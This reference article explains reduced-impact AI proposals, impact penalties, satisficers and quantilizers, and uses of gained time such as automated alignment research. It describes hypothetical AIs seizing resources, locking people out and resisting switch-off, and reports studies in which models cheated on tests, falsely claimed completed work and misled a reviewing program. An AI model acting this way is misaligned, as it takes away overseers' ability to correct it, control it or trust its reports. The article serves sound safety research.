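# Reduced impact: limiting an AI's effects on the world so that humans have time to correct errors

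## What reduced impact means

Reduced impact, also called low impact, is a proposed safety property of artificial intelligence (AI). An AI has reduced impact if switching it on makes little important difference to the world beyond the task its designers gave it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the idea in 2012 as a precaution against mistakes in an AI's goals. If the goal is wrong but the AI has done very little beyond its task, people still have time to notice and fix the mistake. Armstrong was thinking of systems much more capable than people. Researchers have since tried versions of the idea in small simulated worlds and on AI agents built from language models.

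The proposal borrows some terms from decision theory. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about a result, such as a person, a chess program or software that sorts e-mail. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Agents seldom know what an action will lead to, so they work with its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An action with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 10% chance of an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 0.9. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, even if the next best is only slightly worse.

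A superintelligent system is an AI far more capable than humans. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reserves the term for systems that outperform human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Armstrong also includes "narrow" superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people only in the domain where it acts.

### Two intuitions

*The mathematics of reduced impact* (Armstrong, 2012) begins with chess. Someone playing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, cannot predict its moves but can predict losing, because they know the machine plays to win. Armstrong thought the same of any unrestricted superintelligent AI, writing that "the AI's motivation is the most important fact we know", where motivation means the goal it maximises. If that goal is the number of little smiley faces in the universe, it hardly matters who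 becomes the next president of the United States.

His second intuition is the converse. If an AI has reduced impact, then "knowing its motivation isn't particularly important", and the world would look much the same if the AI had never existed.

If the goal of a superintelligent AI is an unimportant fact about the future, the AI must have reduced impact. Armstrong hoped to use this test to measure reduced impact, since one can at least try to calculate how much a piece of information changes a forecast. The test doesn't work for weak systems, whose goals are unimportant simply because the systems can't achieve much. To judge a claim that an existing system has reduced impact, one therefore needs to know whether its effects are small by design or only because it lacks ability.

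The definition also depends heavily on the word "important", because every action disturbs the world physically and the disturbance spreads. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of a president whose atoms lie slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. A definition of impact has to separate differences like this, which nobody cares about, from those everybody would care about, such as the AI eliminating humanity in pursuit of its task.

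### The general form

Much of the literature uses the example of an AI that should make a few paperclips. In Armstrong's 2012 version, the AI works in an open factory, and its reward rises with each paperclip up to a thousand. A simpler version gives it a reward of 1 for making at least one paperclip and 0 for making none.

Armstrong and Levinstein write the score that such an AI maximises as

U = u − μR

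Here u is the task reward, the score for doing the assigned job. R is the impact penalty, which grows with the difference the AI makes to the world. The penalty weight μ, written λ in many later papers, is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts against the task reward. U is the task reward minus the weighted penalty.

*Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (Armstrong, 2013) sorts a paperclip AI's options into three kinds. The table illustrates his pattern with figures that are not from the paper.

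| What the AI does | Expected u | R | U, with μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a paperclip or two and little else | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Turns the universe over to making and guarding paperclips | 0.999999 | 100 | about −99 |

Without the penalty, the AI would choose the plan in the last row. That plan's u is only slightly higher, but a maximiser takes any gain in certainty, so capping the task reward does not by itself prevent overreach. The cap matters because it limits how large a penalty the AI will accept. Doing nothing scores 0, so the AI will never choose a plan that scores below 0. If u can never exceed 1, this rules out every plan with μR greater than 1.

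A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post made this argument in reply to a sceptic. Under this argument, the designer has to find an R that gives every dangerous plan a penalty above 1 and some useful plan a penalty below 1. The commenter thought this was feasible for an AI in a sealed box over a single hour, but doubted it was feasible for anything more generally useful.

Now suppose the AI earned one point for every paperclip, without limit. The reward for making a trillion paperclips would outweigh a penalty of 100, or even of a billion. Armstrong and Levinstein bound u to prevent the AI from accepting a large penalty for a larger reward. They add that it should be fairly easy to get close to the maximum. Otherwise, the AI would have a reason to take drastic steps for the last part of its reward.

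R has no upper limit in the paper's scheme, so the more impact the AI has, the more it loses. If R were capped, damage beyond some level would add nothing to the penalty. But whether R is unlimited depends on how one measures impact, and the paper is a little imprecise about this. One of its measures is the difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. With that measure, μ must be large enough for the penalty on a dangerous plan to outweigh the whole of u.

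The AI calculates R from its own estimates of how likely various futures are. Strictly speaking, a utility function scores outcomes without reference to anyone's beliefs about them, so U is not quite a utility function. Armstrong and Levinstein list this as a known problem with the approach, because an AI that can modify itself might change the part that makes the estimates.

### Neighbouring proposals

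Reduced impact is one of several ways to address the danger of a badly chosen goal. According to Armstrong and Levinstein, the most standard way is to add prohibitions, such as telling an AI to make paperclips but not to kill or imprison anyone. The list of prohibitions has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful and can do more things that nobody thought to forbid. An impact penalty instead counts any large change against the AI, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

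"Friendly AI" is an older name for an AI with goals close enough to human values that people could safely let it act freely. Reduced impact, by contrast, should work even if the AI's goal is as crude as making paperclips. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) say the hope is to find a target that is easier to specify than the full range of human values. They also argue that the target must still include some human values, since only what people care about can determine which changes are relevant.

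Physical confinement, or "boxing", tries to stop an AI from reaching the outside world. Armstrong's 2013 paperclip AI is in a box, but he assumes that it could easily get out, and he puts tools in the box that would help it take over the universe. The impact penalty therefore has to restrain the AI, while the box and its surroundings are there to erase the small traces of its work.

Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to be corrected. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes it as preserving humans' ability to intervene even when intervention conflicts with the agent's current objectives. A corrigible AI might rebuild a continent on request and stop when told to, while a reduced-impact AI might make only a few paperclips but have no provision for a stop button.

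Unlike all of these, reduced impact penalises good changes along with bad ones. Armstrong and Levinstein say they want low *negative* impact, but they penalise impact in general because nobody can define the negative kind in advance. Marklund and colleagues propose a definition of catastrophe that also compares the actual course of events with a baseline in which nobody deploys the agent, but it judges how good each is by the designer's own preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm relative to that baseline, but hardly a catastrophic amount. An AI that cured every cancer would come out far above the baseline, but an impact penalty would give it a bad score for its enormous impact unless its designers had exempted the cure.

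### How the idea developed

In his 2012 post, Armstrong offered four rough ways to quantify impact and asked whether anyone knew of mathematics that would make them rigorous. Some replies raised an objection that has persisted since, that an AI with a huge penalty tied to the state of the world might use a great deal of power to keep the world from changing.

By February 2013 he was treating "domesticity", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, as another name for reduced impact. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* introduced the term to a wider audience the following year. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, quotes the book's central passage on domesticity, which describes motivating a system to limit itself to "acting on a small scale, within a narrow context". The standard example is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions.

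Bostrom classed domesticity as a way to shape what an AI is motivated to do, rather than limit what it can do. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 14* (2014) notes that domesticity might combine well with physical containment, because the AI would be trapped and would also not want to escape. Danaher worried that the AI's understanding of a small area of impact would have to match ours, which is the same problem the word "important" raises, and he thought this a significant engineering challenge.

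In November 2013, Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI* replaced the paperclip example with a comet on course for Earth. A superintelligent AI supplies the coordinates for aiming a laser, switches itself off, and leaves no other sign that it ever ran. It is allowed to affect the future only through the message containing the coordinates. Armstrong conceded that he had mainly described an AI with no other channels of influence, "rather than a reduced impact AI per se". The content of the message can still have an enormous effect on the world.

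The 2015 paper with Levinstein, a philosopher at the same institute, gathered these proposals. Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, announced it as a write-up of the various ideas so far. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, discussed much the same property under the name "low-impact agent". Naiff and Goel also connect the idea with his puzzle of how to make an AI place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else, which is the low-impact requirement.

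Between 2018 and 2020, machine learning researchers took up the subject. They set aside the question of whether the AI had ever existed and used small simulated environments, where a program could compare an action's effects with those of a harmless alternative. They penalised an agent for making states of its environment harder to reach, or for changing how well it could achieve goals other than its own. As in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, the agent's score was a reward minus a weighted penalty.

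Interest has returned with language-model agents, which send messages and edit files on a user's behalf. Overman and Bayati adapt one of the earlier penalties so that a group of weaker overseers can restrain a stronger agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on office tasks and counts "collateral damage", or changes the user did not authorise. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do one another favours that may damage an absent team's work. A penalty on that damage cut the harm rate among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

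These last two works define side effects more narrowly than Armstrong does. One checks actions against a list of permissions, and the other penalises a harm that its designers had already identified. Neither tests whether the world as a whole would look much the same without the agent. Good results are therefore evidence about those permissions and that harm, but they don't establish whether the agent's overall impact is small.

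### The choices a designer has to make

Naiff and Goel divide the problem into three parts: a default world to compare with, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what an action will do. A complete design requires more decisions than these three, and the order in which they are made matters.

The designer first has to choose a comparison world against which to measure change. For the paperclip AI, it might be the world in which nobody switched the AI on, the factory as it stood at the start, or whatever would follow if the AI stopped now. The AI uses wire and electricity and may slightly change the price of steel, so the designer must then decide which of these differences count and how to combine them into a single measure, R.

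The penalty weight μ converts units of impact into units of task reward, so it makes sense to choose μ only after R has a scale. If μ is too high, the AI makes no paperclips, and if μ is too low, the penalty doesn't limit the AI's impact.

A designer who wants useful work from the AI has to exempt some effects from the penalty. The paperclips are themselves a change, and someone may pick them up and use them. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that even the news that the AI had done anything could influence economic policy and the future development of AI. Each exemption also gives the AI a way to do harm without losing any score.

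The last step is to check, without relying on the AI's penalty R, that little has changed and that the AI has not found a loophole its designers missed. The AI calculates R itself, so a low R shows only that the AI's estimate of its impact is low. Armstrong and Levinstein warn against relying on a series of patches, because people stop patching when they can no longer think of reasons why a design is unsafe, which may happen well before it is safe. They thought a proof that no problems remained would be very useful, but they did not have one.

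## What limited impact would give humans time to do

In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong names three uses for the time a reduced-impact AI would leave people. They could correct errors, perfect their security systems, and "maybe even" bootstrap their way from a non-friendly design to a friendly one. Bootstrapping means building a trustworthy AI with the help of a limited one that nobody fully trusts.

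Armstrong covers all three in half a sentence and doesn't discuss what would make the time useful. At a minimum, the fault has to become visible, people have to be able to undo its effects, and someone has to be able and willing to act.

### Correcting errors

Suppose the designers of the paperclip AI reward it for every paperclip a camera sees, and the AI learns to hold photographs of paperclips up to the camera. If the AI has reduced impact, the mistake wastes only some wire and printer ink. The owner will notice the mistake when the box that should contain paperclips is empty, and can then switch off the AI and change the reward.

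Other errors are harder to correct. An AI that advises a bank may slightly favour one group of customers for years before anyone checks. If an AI publishes instructions for making a pathogen, nobody can withdraw them, however quickly people notice. A company that earns money from a faulty AI may keep it running despite knowing about the fault.

Reduced impact mainly helps humans undo the damage from an AI's errors. But it can make those errors harder to find, since small effects attract less attention than large ones.

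Some faults also stay hidden until a system becomes more capable. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference on AI safety, describes one in the impact penalty. Suppose the designers define impact as the number of things an action affects. A weak AI has a simple model of the world in which most actions leave most things unchanged, so the penalty steers it towards plans that affect few things. A stronger AI understands that every action, even switching a transistor, slightly affects everything in its future. All plans then receive the same maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences which one the AI chooses. Testers would have seen good behaviour until then, and by the time it changed, the AI might be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

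Humans could relax the limits gradually, lowering the penalty weight μ a little at a time, so that the first visible mistake is small. This should work for faults that grow with the amount of impact the AI accepts, but it doesn't help with Arbital's example, where the fault depends on what the AI knows.

Arbital also suggests a more modest use for an impact measure. If people can't specify in advance which effects to allow, the AI could list a plan's large effects in order of size and ask its operators about them. The operators would then learn of an error before it did harm, as long as the measure didn't miss a large effect.

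### Repeated chances to repair an error

A simple model, original to this reference work, shows how much the chance of finding an error matters. Its numbers are made up for illustration.

A simple model divides time into rounds of, say, a month. In each round, the error remains recoverable with probability r. If it does, people find and fix it in that round with probability d. If they don't, another round follows. If the error stops being recoverable, the harm is permanent and the process ends.

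Let P be the chance that people eventually fix the error. To succeed, they must get through the current round and then either fix the error now or start again from the same position:

P = r × [d + (1 − d)P]

Solving for P gives

P = rd / (1 − r(1 − d))

| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| d = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

A successful impact penalty raises r. If people have a 30% chance of finding and fixing the error in each round, raising r from 0.5 to 0.99 changes the likely outcome from disaster to repair. If their chance is only 2%, the same increase still leaves about a one-in-three chance of permanent harm.

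The odds of repair against permanent harm are rd to 1 − r. When r is close to 1, doubling d therefore improves the odds about as much as halving 1 − r, the risk of irrecoverable harm. A developer with a slow-acting AI and poor inspection may gain more by spending money on inspection than on a stricter penalty. If d is zero, P is zero for every r below 1, because an error that nobody can find will eventually do permanent harm.

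The model treats r and d as independent, but a stricter penalty may raise r while lowering d, by making the AI's faults less visible. The model also holds d constant, but d should fall over time, because an error that has survived twenty inspections is probably one that the inspectors are bad at finding. Real systems have more than one error, and a repair can introduce another. In addition, d combines noticing a fault with being able and willing to fix it, though these can fail separately. Realistic values would have to come from records of how long people took to notice and stop real incidents.

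### Perfecting security systems

Security systems for AI include barriers to contain it, monitoring of what it is doing, and ways to switch it off. It's difficult to know whether they would hold against a superintelligent system without testing them on one, and if they failed, humans might not be able to run another test.

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), K. Eric Drexler, who worked at the same institute as Armstrong, considers what to do if AI systems can already improve themselves rapidly, their inner workings are effectively opaque, and nobody has fully solved the problem of controlling them. He assumes that people will use these systems anyway because of the profits, scientific knowledge and medical benefits they offer.

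He lists three possible benefits of "transitional" safety measures. They can give researchers more time to study long-term control, let them experiment with working AI technologies that may surprise them, and perhaps let them use superintelligent problem-solving to manage superintelligence. Armstrong's security systems would need such experiments, and the last benefit is close to his bootstrapping.

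Drexler proposes limiting what an AI knows, rather than penalising its changes to the world as Armstrong does. His scheme uses the idea of minimum description length (MDL), the size of the shortest description of something. One AI rewrites another to be as small as possible while keeping its ability to learn. Vocabulary, history and plans for the outside world all take up space, so the rewriting should remove most of them. People then teach copies of the small system only what a narrow job requires, such as proving theorems. They can also restart each copy from a saved state, or checkpoint, so that it doesn't accumulate information from its tasks.

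Checkpoints let researchers return to an earlier version of a system and develop it differently, but they restore only the AI. If a system had persuaded a tester to send a copy of it elsewhere, reloading yesterday's version would not delete that copy. Drexler's experiments therefore still depend on the AI having little effect on the world outside the test, and an impact penalty might help limit that effect.

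Drexler also assumes that self-improvement comes before AI agents become dangerous, or that researchers can bring about this order by redeveloping from an early checkpoint. Researchers could then build their controls before any system has a reason to oppose them. If dangerous agents came first, a system under test might hide the weaknesses that testers were looking for.

An impact penalty could be useful in testing even if no finished product had one. Some of the many unfinished versions a system passes through in training may have goals that the designers never intended, and a penalty would limit what those versions could do. Designers could also start with a strict penalty and relax it as an AI gathers evidence about what people want. Such an AI might begin with laundry and dishes and run a company years later. In that case the AI, rather than humans, would use the time to correct its errors,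 and it would need evidence good enough to reveal them.

### Bootstrapping to a trustworthy AI

Bootstrapping requires more of a limited AI than the other uses do, because people have to rely on its research. A mistake in a safety argument may cause no trouble until someone relies on that argument to build the next system, and by then it may be too late to undo the mistake. People also need a way to keep the impact penalty from blocking useful research.

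*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a current version of the plan. It starts with an AI agent that people have confirmed is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. This agent helps research how to align a slightly more capable successor, which means making the successor's goals and behaviour match what people intend. If the evidence is good enough, the developers deploy the successor, which then helps with the next one. The hope is that each agent can manage the research for the next if the gap in capability stays small.

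Their main worry is that this could go wrong even if no agent sabotages the work. Much alignment research depends on judgements that people can't easily check, such as what an honesty test shows about an AI in a situation too dangerous to test. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Suppose an agent writes ten papers giving evidence that its successor is safe, and all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave. A reviewer who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident that the successor is safe.

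Present systems already make such research hard to trust. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still fairly easily catch many of these errors. In most sciences, later work corrects the mistakes that reviewers miss, but here an over-optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone corrects it.

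The evidence is more encouraging for problems that people already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults of language models to fix, including deception, giving in to users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours.

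A separate program scored every trained model on three to five public tests of the fault. It measured how far the method had closed the gap between the original model and a perfect result, then took the geometric mean across the tests. A method that made no progress on one test therefore scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger AI.

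For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not been working towards. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better on almost every fault.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, allowing each up to eight hours. Their proposals covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy trials. Giving fresh agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

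A smaller study comes closest to bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher on a general capability index (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours and used about 2,400 training examples to raise the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score came from the same kind of audit on which Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve results. The researchers didn't test whether the gains in either study would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

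The researchers found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents disguised forbidden data or misled the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating became a reported result. But the same model both ran the agents and confirmed the cheating, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared training may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

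These experiments show that AI can speed up repair once people have found an error and built a test for it. They provide little evidence about whether AI can find faults that nobody has thought to test for, or faults that appear only after days of work. The agents also worked under rules, isolation and monitoring, with no impact penalty, so the results don't show that a reduced-impact AI could do the same research.

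### Using a limited AI for one protective act

Yudkowsky has a more drastic plan for gaining time, which is to use a limited AI for one act that prevents anyone else's AI from destroying the world. The usual term is a "pivotal act", which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't reduce the danger from AI.

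One example is an AI that builds a machine for scanning human brains and then runs fifty researchers as software at 10,000 times normal speed. Each could do about 27 years of work in a day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer have to hurry. Another example is an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, perhaps only temporarily.

The AI for such a job would carry out orders of limited scope. *Task AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities) gives several reasons why such an AI may be safer than one that pursues long-term goals on its own. It could ask its users about unclear orders, it would need only enough power for the task, and its work would come to an end. Its designers would have to specify an acceptable way of doing one task, which may be simpler than specifying everything people value. The page describes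 the improvement as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

Reduced impact is in tension with using an AI to save the world, which, like curing every cancer, would incur a huge penalty unless the designers exempted it. According to Arbital, without an exemption a low-impact AI might carry out the act in the way least likely to work, or take further steps to restore the earlier level of danger. Making the AI weak enough to be harmless doesn't solve the problem. Arbital's example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which is perfectly safe but can't perform a pivotal act.

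In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks only for an AI that completes a pivotal engineering task without killing everyone. It doesn't need to share exact human values or come with a proof of safety. But the AI acts once, on a scale where a serious error may be permanent, so people would have to find the error before it acts.

Humans would also have to be willing to use the AI, and to use it well. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* doubts that the people in charge would dare to try, and warns that a weak attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear conflict. *Task AGI* raises the opposite concern, that people using an AI that follows orders will keep being tempted to misuse it.

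In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch (2022) objects to a laboratory even planning an act like Yudkowsky's example of burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI systems. He argues that such a plan would frighten the laboratory's rivals into hurrying to act first. He would rather have many states and companies each take part of the necessary action, and he imagines a network that detects rogue AI and disables its hardware with electromagnetic pulses. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky asked who would run this network and what they would do to countries that refused monitoring. He thought the proposal sounded less frightening than his own mainly because it was vaguer.

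### Competitors who accept no limits

The case for gaining time assumes that nobody else builds a dangerous AI in the meantime. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky argues that even a handful of cooperating projects or major governments could not stop someone else from building a lethal AGI three months or two years later, unless the governments were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

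The repair model can include a deadline. Suppose r is 0.99 and d is 0.02, but a competitor's unlimited system ends the process after ten rounds. The chance of a fix by then is only about 0.17, compared with 0.66 without a deadline. If d is 0.3, the chance of a fix before the deadline is still about 0.94. Competition therefore reduces the chance of a fix most when errors are hard to find, and quick inspection helps more than a long wait that nobody can guarantee.

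Competing developers also have reasons to drop the limits. An impact penalty takes computing power and engineering time, and a careful developer who begins with a high μ and lowers it slowly will release useful products later than less careful competitors. If many developers can build powerful AI, the first to set μ too low could cause the harm that all the others were trying to avoid.

Drexler has a partial reply. People will probably use superintelligent systems whatever the risks, so he looks for low-risk ways to give them much of what they want. This works only if the limited systems are good enough to reduce demand for riskier ones. Agreements between developers could also help, but they would need some means of enforcement.

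Ending competition might not give humans enough time. Cederborg (2024) suggests in the title of a post that shutting down all competing projects "might not buy a lot of time", because of "internal time pressure". A project without rivals could still have impatient funders, or leaders who want the benefits soon.

### From gaining time to a good future

An impact measure also leaves open how people should get from a period of limited AI to a good and stable future. It doesn't specify human values, and a low-impact AI may be much easier to make safe than to make useful.

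Even without one large, sudden change, many AI systems could together make events faster and more complicated until people no longer understand them well enough to choose a direction. Anyone who wanted to pause would fear that others would carry on. People would then want AI to help with tasks such as negotiating agreements, improving institutions and managing new technologies, all of which change the world. It's hard to see why the disastrous outcomes should score higher on a general measure of impact than the good ones.

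One reply is that reduced impact was only meant as a precaution against catastrophic mistakes by powerful systems. It would be most useful in a world where people had the technology to transform everything quickly but had agreed not to, and were mainly worried about doing so by accident. Such restraint would be unprecedented, and someone who thinks it unlikely has less reason to value an impact penalty. They could still find the research useful if it clarified related questions, such as how a change in the world differs from a change in what people can do.

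## Why a superintelligent system has a large impact by default

An impact penalty is worth having only if a powerful AI would otherwise do much more than its task requires. It is easy to believe that an AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible would do this, but less obvious that an AI trying to make only one would. The argument that the second AI is also dangerous depends on how a maximiser chooses between plans.

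### From a modest goal to a drastic plan

In Armstrong's chess comparison, people can predict that Deep Blue will win because it searches for the best reply to each of its opponent's moves. But it doesn't aim to keep its pawns and will sacrifice any of them for a better position. Similarly, if a superintelligent AI's goal is to make one paperclip, people can expect a paperclip, but they can't infer from the goal that the factory or the town will still be there afterwards.

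Suppose the paperclip AI gets a reward of either 1 or 0 and has two plans. The modest plan is to bend a piece of wire, which works with probability 0.99. It fails if the wire snaps, the power fails or somebody switches the AI off. The drastic plan is to seize the power supply, build thousands of spare machines and lock everyone out, which works with probability 0.9999. Because the reward is either 1 or 0, these illustrative probabilities are also the expected rewards, so a maximiser takes the drastic plan for a gain of 0.0099.

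A person would reject the drastic plan because of what it does to the town, but the AI's task reward depends only on the paperclip. Damage to anything else does not lower the reward unless the designers add something like an impact penalty.

The AI's choice also depends on its ability. Suppose people would stop the drastic plan with probability s, leaving the AI without a paperclip. The plan's expected score is then 0.9999 × (1 − s), which is higher than the quiet plan's 0.99 only if s is below about 0.0099. A weak AI would probably get caught, so it makes its paperclip quietly. A superintelligent AI with the same goal may be more than 99% sure of success, so it carries out the drastic plan. Good behaviour from the weak AI is therefore little evidence that the superintelligent one will behave well.

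Making the ordinary task more reliable helps somewhat. If the modest plan worked with probability 0.999, the AI would take the drastic plan only if s were below about 0.0009. But an AI can avoid this trade-off by making the paperclip first and taking its precautions afterwards.

### Checking a finished job

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI might not stop after making them, because it can never completely rule out that it has miscounted or that its memory of making them is false.

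Suppose the AI's first count of its paperclips has a one in a thousand chance of missing an error, and an independent second count reduces this to one in a million. If a recount found a paperclip missing, the AI could replace it, so every recount raises the expected score slightly, while stopping doesn't. The AI therefore keeps checking, and it may build better sensors and more computers to look for subtler mistakes. This is the problem of over-verification. Armstrong describes it in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, where he writes that an out-of-control paperclip AI might fill the universe with better ways of counting the paperclips it already had.

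People rarely keep recounting paperclips like this because they have other things to do, whereas an AI with a single goal gives up nothing by continuing. A small penalty for using time and energy would end the recounting once the expected gain from another count fell below the penalty, but the designer would have to define the penalty so that it covered everything the AI could use.

### Why resources help with almost any goal

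In both examples, the AI ends up seeking machines, energy and protection from interference, although none of these is part of its goal. This is usually called instrumental convergence, which means that agents with very different goals have reasons to take the same intermediate steps. An AI needs metal to make paperclips and computers to prove theorems, and it has to stay switched on to do either.

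A simple count suggests why so many goals favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can spend all its money now, which leads to one particular outcome, or keep it, which leaves nine other outcomes open. If the ten outcomes have random utilities, the best one is among the nine in 90% of cases, so most such goals favour keeping the money.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) generalises this kind of reasoning to any "retargetable" agent, meaning one whose choices change in a suitable way when someone changes a setting such as its utility function. This includes agents that choose at random from their better options, as well as exact maximisers.

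Such a count gives every possible goal equal weight, but training doesn't pick goals at random. Developers who reward an AI for returning unused money may well get an AI that returns it. Given the argument, it would be unsurprising if an AI sought resources without anyone intending it, but the argument doesn't establish how likely a particular trained system is to do so.

### Stopping at "good enough"

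One obvious remedy is to limit the AI's effort instead of its effects. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan with an expected utility above a chosen level. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an AI with a target of nine paperclips, which meets its target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

Armstrong doubted that a satisficer able to change its own program would remain one. If U is its utility function and A is an agent that will act in future, then

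E(U, if A maximises U) ≥ E(U, if A satisfices U)

where E means the expected value. A maximiser always takes the best available option, while a satisficer sometimes settles for less. A satisficer with a complicated job may therefore find that the easiest way to reach its target is to turn itself into a maximiser and let that agent do the work.

A commenter gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, who goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse and get ten instead. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine and take the ten, which raises her expected total to nine. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

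The commenter admits that the example is contrived. It also depends on Sally choosing one step at a time, since a satisficer that chose a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the first prize. And a satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no need to change. The title of Armstrong's post is therefore too strong as a general claim, but he concludes more carefully that, without exceptionally good rules against such tricks, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

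A satisficer, which aims only for a good enough result, may still have a large impact. If its target is a 90% chance of making a paperclip, both a modest plan and a drastic plan can meet it, and the satisficer has no reason to prefer the modest one. Its choice depends on a tie-breaking rule, which the definition of a satisficer leaves out. It might also build a maximiser as a helper, which could keep going after the satisficer's target was met.

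Several commenters thought Armstrong had defined the satisficer badly. His version sets a target for the *expected* number of paperclips, so a gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips would satisfy it. The expected number is ten, although the AI will almost certainly make none. Capping the reward for each outcome at nine paperclips before taking the expected value avoids this problem. But the agent is then a maximiser with a capped reward, and it would still take the drastic plan to raise its probability of success from 0.99 to 0.9999. Armstrong replied that the first kind of satisficer tends to become a maximiser and the second kind already is one.

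### Choosing at random from ordinary actions

A satisficer needs some reason to prefer ordinary plans, and Jessica Taylor, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute (MIRI), proposed a way to provide one. Her quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, starts from a base distribution that gives every possible action a probability, such as how likely a human is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by the base probabilities. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best 10% of what a person might do.

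Suppose nearly everyone who needed paperclips would bend some wire or buy a box, and one person in a million would do something catastrophic. If the catastrophic action scores best, a maximiser is certain to choose it, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

The general guarantee follows from the way the quantilizer picks. Discarding everything outside the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is never negative. Then

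expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The sum is the expected harm of sampling actions directly from the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 does at most a hundred times as much. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that meet this kind of limit.

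The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, but it is unclear where a trustworthy base distribution would come from, or how anyone would decide on an acceptable risk. Adjusting the risk setting may improve the AI's results for a while and then cause a sudden failure.

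The guarantee is weaker for hard tasks. If only one in a billion of the plans people might try would cure a cancer, q must be around a billionth to give the AI a good chance of success, and the guarantee then allows a billion times the base harm. Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. If each choice carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, an AI that makes 10,000 independent choices has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

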